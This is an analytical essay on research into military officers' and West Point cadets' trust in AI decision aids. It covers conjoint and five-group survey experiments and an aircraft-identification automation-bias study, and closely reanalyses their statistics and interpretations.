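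Performance, stress and workload all looked better with confirmation or veto than with less automation, but trust did not differ significantly among the four conditions. This is weak evidence about officers and strikes, because a wrong label in a simulator has no deadly consequences. The experiment does show that a survey could easily test approval and supervision separately, by telling half of the officers that a person must confirm each target and the other half that the system attacks unless a person stops it.

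### The apparent conflict with the five-group experiment

Lushenko's other experiment from October 2023 seems to contradict the conjoint result. Support for tactical AI under machine oversight differed from the baseline by about 6.5%, and was probably higher. It would be odd for officers who distrust full autonomy, especially in strikes, to favour putting machines in charge on the battlefield.

The conjoint experiment measured only trust, which may explain part of the conflict but probably not all of it. Kreps and colleagues' survey measured both support and trust, and found that full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 of a point on the five-point scale and trust by 0.11, compared with manual control. If officers' support responds to autonomy similarly, it should have fallen along with their trust.

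The wording also differed. Lushenko's description of tactical AI under machine oversight covers machines that direct soldiers on patrol, groups of warships and formations of fighter jets. Those soldiers are still present, and one of them may still pull the trigger, whereas "no human in the loop" suggests much less human involvement.

The two experiments also differed in what officers could compare. In the conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine systems and usually saw several levels of autonomy, so the absence of human control would have stood out. In the five-group experiment, each officer read only one scenario, and Lushenko reports no direct test of human against machine oversight for tactical decisions.

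Sample size is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for most of the conflict. The 6.5% rise would be about 0.23 of a point. With 20 officers in each group, the 95% interval would run from a fall of about half a point to a rise of nearly a full point, which includes a fall as large as the one in the conjoint experiment. With 80 in each group, a fall that large would be unlikely. Either interval would include no change, so support may not have risen.

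The conjoint result deserves more weight because its p-value is below 0.001 and it comes mostly from comparing ratings by the same officers. The differences in wording may well matter too, but measuring their effect would require a survey that gives officers both descriptions.

The trust paradox is consistent with the conjoint result, because officers could support an autonomous weapon more than they trust it and still trust it less than a weapon under shared control.

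## How cadets differ from senior officers

Lushenko and Sparrow's findings in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Armed Forces & Society, October 2024) suggest that cadets are more cautious about AI than military writers often assume. The paper starts from the common assumption that young people will trust AI because they grew up with computers. Even a clear gap between cadets and colonels would be hard to explain, because the two groups differ in rank, age, schooling and experience.

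### The assumption about digital natives

Digital natives have used digital technology since childhood, while digital immigrants came to it later. Modern War Institute's *The Changing Character of Followers* places most senior military leaders in Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980. It calls them digital immigrants because they grew up before most families had a computer or mobile phone.

Army colonel Baird (2023) examined trust in AI across generations as part of a war college group project. The project answered questions from the Army's intelligence chief about how analysts aged 18 to 22 take in information and how that might change by 2040. According to the blog post that presents his work, future recruits are expected to be accustomed to using AI in everyday decisions. They may well be, but people who use a chatbot every day also see it make mistakes and could trust it less as a result.

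Lushenko made a similar assumption when he chose whom to survey. In his 2023 article, he calls war college officers a hard test because they may be more inclined to distrust AI than junior officers are. They know targeting well, and many have made decisions about drones in combat. In his 2026 article, he adds that military organisations tend to be conservative about technologies that threaten their existing missions. By this reasoning, if war college officers trust a system, junior officers probably will too, but that follows only if junior officers are in fact more trusting.

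There are reasons to doubt it. Lushenko himself cites an Ernst & Young report that members of Generation Z (by his definition, people born between 1997 and 2007) are skeptical of AI. He also cites a research review which found that users' high initial trust in AI erodes as it underperforms and makes errors. Regardless of age, newcomers might therefore trust AI more than veterans simply because they have not yet seen it fail.

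The labels don't fit the war college officers very well either. Most were between 36 and 55 in October 2023, so they were born between about 1967 and 1987. Those under about 42 were too young for Generation X, and many had the internet at home as teenagers, so a comparison between cadets and "digital immigrants" would misclassify them.

### What the cadets thought

Lushenko and Sparrow used the typology of centaur, minotaur, mosaic and singleton warfare, and looked at the values and beliefs behind cadets' attitudes. The cadets may be the nearly 500 ROTC cadets Lushenko surveyed in November 2023, but this is unconfirmed. The exact scenarios are also unconfirmed.

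On the podcast that he and his colleagues released in May 2024, Lushenko summarized the main result by saying that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This implies that cadets currently trust minotaur warfare less than strategic AI.

Senior officers seem to lean the other way and to be warier of strategic AI.

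| | War college officers | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical AI under machine oversight | Most support of the four kinds, with no clear fall in trust | Apparently less trust than for strategic AI, though Lushenko thinks training could close the gap |
| Strategic AI | Trust below the baseline, most clearly under machine oversight | Apparently more trust than for minotaur warfare |
| Giving machines full control | Less trust than for shared control | Opposed to handing over decisions entirely |
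| Law and regulation | More trust in regulated systems | More trust when use complies with domestic and international law |

The difference in the first two rows could reflect the jobs the two groups expect to do. A new lieutenant might soon lead a platoon that takes directions from a machine, while a colonel is more likely to work on a staff that gives strategic advice, which software could replace. Each group may be warier of AI that would take over its own decisions. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a survey could do so by asking respondents to imagine themselves in each position.

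Lushenko did not say whether the strategic AI that cadets trust was under human or machine oversight. If a human was in charge, another possible explanation is that cadets simply prefer human control, as senior officers do. One sentence on a podcast, without figures, is not enough to establish that cadets and officers rank the four kinds of warfare differently.

A survey of current attitudes is not enough to test the claim about how training affects cadets' trust in AI. Researchers would have to measure cadets' trust before and after a course and compare them with similar cadets who had not yet taken it. Otherwise, cadets with more AI training might trust AI more only because those already keen on it sought out the training. Lushenko did not describe any such course on the podcast.

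What the course taught would also matter, because a questionnaire would show the same rise in trust whether or not it was justified. Cadets may come to trust a target-recognition program more, with good reason, after watching it succeed and fail on a range and learning when to expect each. They could also come to trust it more because the course kept repeating that AI will win the next war.

In the 2026 article, Lushenko also cites the cadet study for the findings that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, do not endorse leaving decisions entirely to machines, and put weight on compliance with domestic and international law. The last two are similar to what war college officers said in the conjoint experiment, so the two groups have much in common despite being about twenty years apart.

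These answers count against the idea that young people will accept whatever a machine decides. It is unconfirmed whether cadets trust AI more or less on average than war college officers do. These answers don't show it, because a cadet who is enthusiastic about AI could still want a person to make the final decision.

Lushenko suggested on the podcast that cadets may be digital immigrants as much as digital natives. This makes sense for military AI, because a cadet may have had a phone since the age of ten but has probably never taken orders from software or had to decide whether a program has misidentified a target. Lushenko also said that younger people's much greater fluency with gaming and social media makes them somewhat different. These claims could both be true if that fluency helps cadets operate a system without making them trust it.

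### Rank and education within the war colleges

Lushenko reports that trust varied by rank only "to a limited degree" in the conjoint experiment and takes this as a sign of strong professional enculturation. On this view, officers who have spent their careers in the same institution come to think alike about AI.

However, most respondents were field-grade officers, who may never have differed much because they had all passed through the same promotion boards. The similarity between majors and colonels is therefore almost no evidence of how cadets differ from colonels.

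The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between senior and junior members of the class. If 96 officers were split evenly by rank, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between the two halves only if it was at least 0.4 of a point, slightly more than the effect of full autonomy. This calculation assumes that the officers' ratings varied as much as the public's did and that two ratings by the same officer had a correlation of 0.3.

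Lushenko reports a clear direction for only one personal characteristic, education. In the five-group experiment, more educated officers trusted military AI less, after he controlled for the level of decision and type of oversight they had read about. He suggests that greater or more specialised knowledge leads officers to question what AI can do in war.

He may be right, but the finding is about how much schooling officers had, not what they studied. Nearly all American officers have a bachelor's degree, so the comparison is mostly between people with different numbers of advanced degrees. A doctorate in military history would presumably affect someone's view of targeting software differently than one in computer science would. Some of the most educated officers are also doctors, lawyers or other specialists, whose work may give them other reasons for caution.

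He does not give the size of the effect, and the other experiment doesn't clearly support it. The only other finding he reported from the conjoint data was about congressional approval, so if he also checked education there, its effect did not recur among officers at the same two colleges in the same month. The finding is best treated as something to test in a larger survey.

If more schooling lowers trust in AI, cadets should trust it more than war college officers do, because cadets have not finished their first degree. The theory of digital natives predicts the same gap, so finding it would not show which explanation was right.

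### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose a survey in 2023 finds that cadets aged 20 rate their trust in a decision aid at 3.9 out of 5, while colonels aged 45 rate it at 3.4. (These numbers are invented.) One explanation is that people born around 2003 grew up with software that usually worked and will trust it all their lives. The other is that everyone starts out trusting new equipment, and twenty-five years of watching it break lowers their trust by half a point.

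The gap in trust could be generational or come from experience, and the survey results fit both explanations. If it is generational, the cadets will still rate their trust at 3.9 in 2048, when they are 45, and the officer corps will become more trusting simply as today's colonels retire. If it comes from experience, the cadets' rating will have fallen to 3.4 by the time they are senior enough to choose what the Army buys.

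A more complicated statistical analysis of the same survey can't settle the question. Suppose trust changes by *a* points for each year of age and by *b* points for each later year of birth. In a survey taken in 2023, a person's birth year is roughly 2023 minus their age, so someone one year older was also born one year earlier. The difference in their trust is

*a* − *b*

In the example, trust falls by 0.02 points for each extra year of age. This could be due entirely to experience (*a* = −0.02, *b* = 0) or entirely to generation (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.02). People could even become more trusting as they age (*a* = 0.01), but each generation could start out so much more trusting than the last (*b* = 0.03) that the older group still scores lower.

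Repeating the survey every few years would only partly separate the effects of age and birth year, because the AI changes too. A cadet who becomes more trusting between 2023 and 2028 may have changed with age or may be responding to better software. Suppose trust changes by *a* for each year of age, *b* for each later year of birth, and *c* for each calendar year as the software changes. Age plus birth year always equals the year of the survey, so adding the same amount to *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every predicted rating unchanged. Researchers would have to make an assumption about at least one of the three. For instance, they could ask about the same unchanged system each time and assume *c* is zero.

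Rank, combat experience and schooling are easier to separate from age because they don't follow from it exactly. Some ROTC cadets served as enlisted soldiers first, and a few have been to war. If former sergeants trust AI less than classmates who came straight from high school, experience is a more likely cause than rank, since they are all cadets. Age could also explain the difference, because the former sergeants are older, but a survey with enough of them could compare people of similar ages.

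The war college samples are poorly suited to isolating the effect of combat experience, because many of the officers had deployed and Lushenko reports no comparison with those who had not. The closest evidence is the older drone survey, which found no significant effect of combat service but was not about AI.

A gap between cadets and senior officers could also appear without anybody changing their mind. Most cadets will leave the military long before reaching a war college. If those most enthusiastic about AI leave early for jobs at technology companies, the officers who remain will be more skeptical, on average, than their original class was. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same cadets for years, including those who resign.

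Surveying mid-career officers would be much quicker. These samples cover cadets and war college students, who are at opposite ends of an officer's first 25 years, but include few of the lieutenants and Army captains in between. If trust were much lower among officers with only a few years of service, who are nearly as young as cadets, a generational explanation would be much less plausible.

### Differences between the services

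Surveys like those at the two war colleges and West Point may have been done at the Air Force and Naval academies, the Naval Postgraduate School, Air University, the Marine Corps University or the Army's staff college, but this is unconfirmed.

Both war colleges also teach officers from other services, so some airmen and Marines may have answered Lushenko's questions. His account of the results does not compare the services or the two colleges. Either comparison would have been weak, because splitting the conjoint sample evenly between the colleges gives the same 0.4-point threshold as splitting it by rank, and a handful of Marines would be too few to show much about the Marine Corps.

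The conjoint scenarios were also a slightly odd test for naval officers, because they described "US Army forces" adopting the technology and included no ships or submarines. An officer who has trusted their life to software that defends a destroyer against missiles might have much firmer views about that software.

Officers' views may well differ by service because the services have different experience with automation. Naval officers may have served with automatic defences such as Aegis, whereas infantry officers are more used to a person firing each weapon. This could make naval officers more comfortable with supervised autonomy, or more aware of how it goes wrong. A useful survey would ask both groups about the same ship and the same ground vehicle. Otherwise, a difference between sailors' and soldiers' answers could just reflect the different systems they were asked about.

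Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* appeared in a journal published by the US Air Force's Air University, but it surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, in 2019. It examined how future junior officers saw the risks and benefits of these weapons, since junior officers will play a central part in introducing them. The same is true in the United States, but the Australians' answers can't be assumed to match those of American cadets, particularly as they gave them years before most people had used a chatbot.

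### Being used to a technology

Even if young officers do turn out to trust AI more, their seniors should not necessarily defer to them. On the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow described two ways to tell the story of a generation growing up with a technology. In one, people gain wisdom, as when decades of using the internet showed that their elders' fears about what it would do to everyone's brains were silly. In the other, the fears were justified, but the technology is now so common that nobody notices what they have lost.

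Sparrow left open which story is true of digital technology. He argued that familiarity is consistent with both, so being used to something "doesn't necessarily mean" understanding it well. A lieutenant who has followed a phone's directions since learning to drive may find it natural to follow a targeting program's recommendation without knowing what data the program uses or being able to tell when it is wrong.

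Sparrow warned that commanders can't assume that the younger people who will use the systems share their attitudes, and that their plans may go wrong if they do. For example, a colonel who distrusts AI might write rules to stop soldiers from relying on it when they already ignore it, or the reverse.

Older officers may have enough practice working without AI to notice its errors, while cadets mostly do not. Lushenko described a war college exercise that split a class into three groups. One planned a military operation with no AI, another used AI to check whether it had missed anything, and the last used AI from the start to draft a policy. He said that comparing their experiences highlighted the importance of having the expertise to "call BS" on what the AI produces.

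This was a classroom exercise, and Lushenko gave no scores for the plans, so it doesn't show how much expertise helped. It also involved only experienced officers. Including cadets would show whether they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which matters more than whether they rate their trust half a point higher.

Telling a lieutenant to verify a target before firing does little good if she has only ever found targets with software's help. Lushenko recommends that officers at each rank from lieutenant to colonel first learn to plan without AI, then add it once they have mastered the concepts. Sparrow pointed to airlines, which he thinks have handled automation well by training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills they need to check them.

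## Whether cadets follow wrong advice from a machine

In the West Point experiment, cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, received advice that was often wrong, and could then change their answers. They switched to an AI's wrong answer less than half as often as young civilians who had done the same task three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment in May 2025 and published it a year later, suggest that West Point's training partly explains the difference. But the cadets were much better than the civilians at identifying the aircraft, which may explain most of the difference.

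### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can rely on a decision aid too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of defaulting to the system's automated settings.

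The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Officers can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and reducing one error can easily increase the other. An officer who ignores every recommendation never follows a wrong one, but also rejects all the right ones. An officer with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its reliability justifies, and so should avoid both errors.

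Before the experiment, Kahn and her co-authors thought cadets might show more automation bias than civilians, because officers who need to decide quickly might defer to software, or less, because training might teach them to check it. Either way, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians, because military training encourages the use of decision aids.

### The earlier experiment with civilians

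Horowitz and Kahn designed the task for a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to three features (wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape). They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right.

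Ten real rounds followed, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first five, the pictures partly obscured the aircraft. In the harder last five, the pictures could hide one of the three features completely.

After giving a first answer, the respondent usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Respondents read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three differences produced eight kinds of advice. The respondent then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. In a ninth version, the control, the team could not reach the respondent, and the first answer stood.

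Horowitz and Kahn's main result was that switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. They scored background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background switched after 20% of AI recommendations, those with somewhat more after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

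Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because about half of the advice was right. If experts switch less, they may be ignoring good advice as well as bad. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence against this. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

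### The cadets and their comparison group

The cadets did the same task. To find similar civilians, Kahn and her co-authors selected the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This group matched the cadets in age but in little else.

| | West Point cadets, 2025 | Civilians, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
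| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The last row matters most. The civilians scored 52% with no time limit, barely better than guessing between two answers. Their scores also varied from person to person about as much as guesses would. Many of them apparently hadn't understood the task or weren't trying very hard.

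The cadets also knew more about AI. Thirty-three of them (14%) answered both quiz questions about it correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey.

### What the cadets thought of AI

After the ten rounds, respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. Kahn and her co-authors report net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

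| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets saw more benefit in AI than the civilians and were more worried about its dangers. They were less likely to think it was sinister, and they doubted that it was more accurate than people. Net agreement that they wanted to use AI in daily life was just over 50 in both groups.

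These figures are the percentage of people who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treats them as the percentage who agreed, reporting that about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about AI's dangers. A net figure of 36.2 could mean that 68% of cadets agreed and 32% disagreed, while 16.2 could mean that 58% of civilians agreed and 42% disagreed. The share of cadets who worried would then be far less than twice the share of civilians.

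Kahn and her co-authors also combined the statements into an index of trust in AI, scored from 0 to 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59. The researchers report this small difference as highly significant, but they counted each person ten times in the test, once for every round. Counting each person once would reduce the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The cadets' lead in AI background is so large that it would easily remain significant after the same correction.

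The civilians gave their answers before the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, young people in general may have become both more excited and more worried about AI, so the differences may not be specific to West Point.

Attitudes may not predict behaviour well. In the West Point data, people's trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a similar result from an Army laboratory. Seventeen military aviators juggled four tasks in a simulator and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With only seventeen people, the study could have missed a moderate link between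 trust and use, but it is a reason to give the cadets' behaviour more weight than their stated attitudes.

### Which advice they followed

Kahn and her co-authors measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture, and only for advice from the AI. They defined following the advice as switching to the answer it recommended. Switching after wrong advice counted as automation bias, and failing to switch after right advice counted as algorithm aversion.

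The published percentages are easy to reproduce from the counts:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice (algorithm aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the difference in algorithm aversion is not.

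Kahn and her co-authors also estimate automation bias after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%), about twice the percentages in the table.

The adjustment accounts for almost none of the doubling. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions involved an AI, so about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice. The actual total is 516. The 3.9% therefore seems to be a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and cadets had no wrong advice to follow.

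The adjusted estimates use only rounds with wrong advice, which should be half of each group's total, or about 258 rounds for the cadets and 796 for the civilians. Twenty out of 258 is 7.8%, and 143 out of 796 is 18.0%, both very close to the adjusted figures. The analysis covers 870 rounds instead of about 1,050, probably largely because some people skipped the questions about trust.

The higher figures, about one time in twelve for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians, are the better guide to how often people follow an AI when it is wrong. The adjusted analysis also accounts for several answers coming from the same person, which makes the difference between the groups less certain than the first test suggests (p ≈ 0.01). The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the civilians', but the data are compatible with odds from about 20% to 80% lower.

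The figures for algorithm aversion have a worse problem. If the AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, then 229 failures to switch would mean that cadets rejected right advice 89% of the time. The civilians' rate would be 90%. That nine in ten people turned down a correction from the AI is hard to believe. Most of them probably already had the right answer. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, heard the same from the AI and kept his answer would count as averse to algorithms because he had not switched.

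Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge part of this problem, saying that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. But someone who agrees with the AI hasn't rejected its advice, so the 44.4% and 45.1% are poor measures of how often either group rejected good advice.

### Two sets of switching rates

The article also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The summary tables list 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Kahn and her co-authors do not explain the difference.

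The figures in the tables are probably plain switching rates, which count any change of answer. They exclude the rounds without advice, and the 23% for civilians matches the switching rate Horowitz and Kahn report for their whole sample.

The figures in the text are about half as large, so they may count only switches after wrong advice while still dividing by all rounds with advice. That explanation would fit the other results. For AI advice, the figures in the text are 6.5% for cadets and 12.1% for civilians, compared with 3.9% and 9.0% in the easier rounds alone. Wrong advice should mislead more people in the harder rounds, where they often couldn't check it. But this is a guess that only the researchers could confirm.

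Cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups hardly depends on which set is right, although the meaning of the next result does.

### How well tested the adviser was

According to the figures in the text, the cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%; p < 0.001). The civilians switched at about the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%).

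Kahn and her co-authors interpret this as a sign of justified confidence, since a well-tested adviser deserves more trust than an untested one. That rule is sensible for a young officer, but the well-tested adviser in the experiment was no more accurate. The researchers decided at random whether each adviser gave right or wrong advice, and after the practice rounds respondents received no feedback that might have revealed this. If the figures in the text count only switches to wrong answers, praise for an adviser's testing made cadets nearly twice as likely to be misled.

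Cadets also aren't the only group that responds to the description. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample of adults, people switched more when the adviser was described as well tested. The young, university-educated civilians look unusual in this respect.

The cadets switched almost as often for the human analyst (6.1% of the time) as for the AI (6.5%). Kahn and her co-authors report how often people followed wrong advice from the AI, but not how often they followed equally wrong advice from the analyst. If those rates were similar, the cadets were less easily misled by advice in general, and the main finding has little to do with automation.

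### Whether AI training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. *Embracing the Future*, Grazier's article for the academy's alumni magazine, describes a compulsory computing course, CY105, in which cadets explore the strengths and weaknesses of AI. In their third year, cadets not majoring in engineering or computer science also learn the basics of implementing machine learning. A compulsory philosophy course has a lab on the ethics of weapons that use AI to make targeting decisions.

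Such teaching could plausibly reduce automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations can reduce this bias through training, design and procedures. Their report includes case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences.

But nothing Grazier describes gives cadets practice at catching a wrong recommendation within seconds, and much of it encourages them to use AI. In spring 2024, for example, instructors replaced the final programming project in CY105 with one in which cadets create something using generative AI. Cadets usually take CY105 in their first year, and those in the experiment were nearly 23 on average, so most had probably taken it before the change.

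The comparison with civilians also can't isolate the effect of training, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, while the civilians only needed to have attended a university. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they were answering an email from their course director about a skill they might one day need. The civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted analysis does not control for nationality.

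Skill at the task is the most obvious rival explanation. Someone who can see that an aircraft has enemy wings has a good reason to reject advice that it is friendly. Someone who is guessing has no such reason, so following a well-tested adviser would be sensible even when the advice turned out to be wrong. Following wrong advice, which counts as bias in a cadet, might therefore be reasonable in a civilian who could not identify the aircraft.

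Kahn and her co-authors adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five questions with two possible answers each measure skill poorly, because someone who guesses every time has a nearly one in five chance of getting at least four right. Adjusting for such a rough score removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest looks like an effect of West Point.

Skill could plausibly explain most of the nine-point gap between cadets and civilians in switching after AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, each extra correct practice answer went with a fall of about 1.1 percentage points in switching. The cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers than the civilians, which would account for only 1.4 points of the gap. But the spread of scores in the sample suggests that only about a fifth of the variation reflected real differences in skill, and the rest was luck. The true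 effect of skill would then be about five times as large, enough to account for about seven of the nine points. This rough calculation assumes that skill has the same effect at every level, and it covers all switching, not just switching to wrong answers.

Military training may be one reason the cadets were better at the task. If so, the finding would suggest teaching officers to recognise aircraft rather than teaching them about AI.

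Across the two groups, people with a stronger AI background were also no less likely to follow wrong advice, once the analysis adjusted for whether they were cadets. This result is not conclusive, because the analysis looked for a straight-line relationship. It could have missed a pattern in which automation bias first rises with knowledge and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts.

### The three years between the surveys

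The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were widely used. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for thinking the comparison is still fair. The first is that identifying aircraft from pictures does not depend on knowing about technology, so people's ability to do it should not have changed. That is probably true, but the study measures whether people accept an AI's advice, and three years of using chatbots could easily have changed that.

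Kahn and her co-authors also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States. But the civilians were students and recent students aged 25 or under, one of the groups quickest to take up chatbots. Kahn and her co-authors also say that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly" due to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

Their last reason is that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the civilian data does not affect. This assumes what the comparison is meant to test.

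The delay could also have made the cadets' advantage look smaller than it is. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people become more likely to follow AI as they go from knowing almost nothing about it to knowing a little, so civilians surveyed in 2025 might have shown more automation bias than those surveyed in 2022. Surveying a new group of civilians would settle the matter fairly cheaply.

Kahn and her co-authors say that they can't definitively prove the effect of training and that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of the article. Yet they conclude that militaries with extensive training "can decrease the risk of automation bias". Defense One goes further in its headline, saying that cadets can be trained to evaluate AI better, which the experiment did not test. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the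 result may not apply to other troops even if training does explain it.

West Point could test the claim by randomly choosing half of its CY105 classes to practise spotting wrong recommendations early in the term. Every class would then do the aircraft task, and the other half would have the same lesson afterwards. All the cadets would have passed the same selection and lived through the same years of AI progress, so a difference between the two groups would be good evidence that the lesson worked.

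### Whether the cadets' trust was better calibrated

In the study by Kahn and her co-authors, the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did, but they were no better at accepting right advice. This only half supports the paper's conclusion that the cadets had better calibrated trust. The researchers had predicted less algorithm aversion among cadets, and they accept that the result counts against this prediction.

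Equal aversion would matter a great deal. A lieutenant may shoot down a friendly aircraft either by ignoring a correct warning that it is friendly or by believing a false report that it is hostile. If training reduced only one of these mistakes, the Army would need another way to reduce the other.

The cadets may have made better use of correct advice than the published rates suggest. If half of the advice was correct, the cadets switched answers after about 29 of 258 correct recommendations (11%) and the civilians after about 78 of 796 (10%). These rates are nearly the same, but the cadets probably made fewer initial mistakes, so they had fewer to correct.

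If each group's first answers were as accurate as during practice, the cadets started with about 59 mistakes in the rounds with right advice and corrected half of them (29), while the civilians started with about 382 and corrected a fifth. These figures are very uncertain, especially for the cadets, because a slightly different split between right and wrong advice would change the 29 a lot. The civilians' first answers were probably better than during practice, because otherwise they would have followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would be strange. If 65% of their first answers were right, they corrected just over a quarter of their mistakes.

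The researchers could replace these guesses with exact figures from data they already have. They would need to count only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the first answer, because only those rounds require people to choose between the AI and their own judgment.

If that count did favour the cadets on both measures, it would show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, but not that their trust was better calibrated. Someone who is good at recognising aircraft can judge the advice without knowing anything about the adviser.

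The experiment is poorly suited to measuring calibration. The advice was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so it was no better than a coin toss. Anyone who could do better than guess would have scored highest by ignoring it, so algorithm aversion would have been the correct policy, though respondents had no way of knowing this. A test of calibration would use one adviser that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 95% of the time, let people see how each performed, and check whether they learned to rely much more on the second.

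### Other experiments with military personnel

Kahn and her co-authors describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. At least one other experiment has studied a similar question. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38, with 126 undergraduates. Each participant chose a convoy route after an automated tool and a human adviser had recommended different ones.

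The special operations group was significantly more likely to choose a route that neither had recommended. They also relied on the automated tool less often than the students, but that difference was not statistically significant. As in the West Point result, military people trusted their own judgment more. The special operations group was also twice as old as the students, and their choices alone don't show whether their judgment was better than the advice.

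The West Point cadets treated the AI and the human analyst almost identically, while the large Israeli experiment on targeting, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security, found a clearer reaction against machines.

The difference may come from the stakes. In a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, a researcher who has tested the question experimentally argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and that claims about automation bias in targeting often lack empirical evidence. The Israelis were deciding whether to approve a strike that could kill civilians, while the cadets were labelling drawings of aircraft, with no consequences for mistakes. Cadets who accept an algorithm's help as readily as a person's in a classroom exercise might trust it much less when deciding whether to fire.
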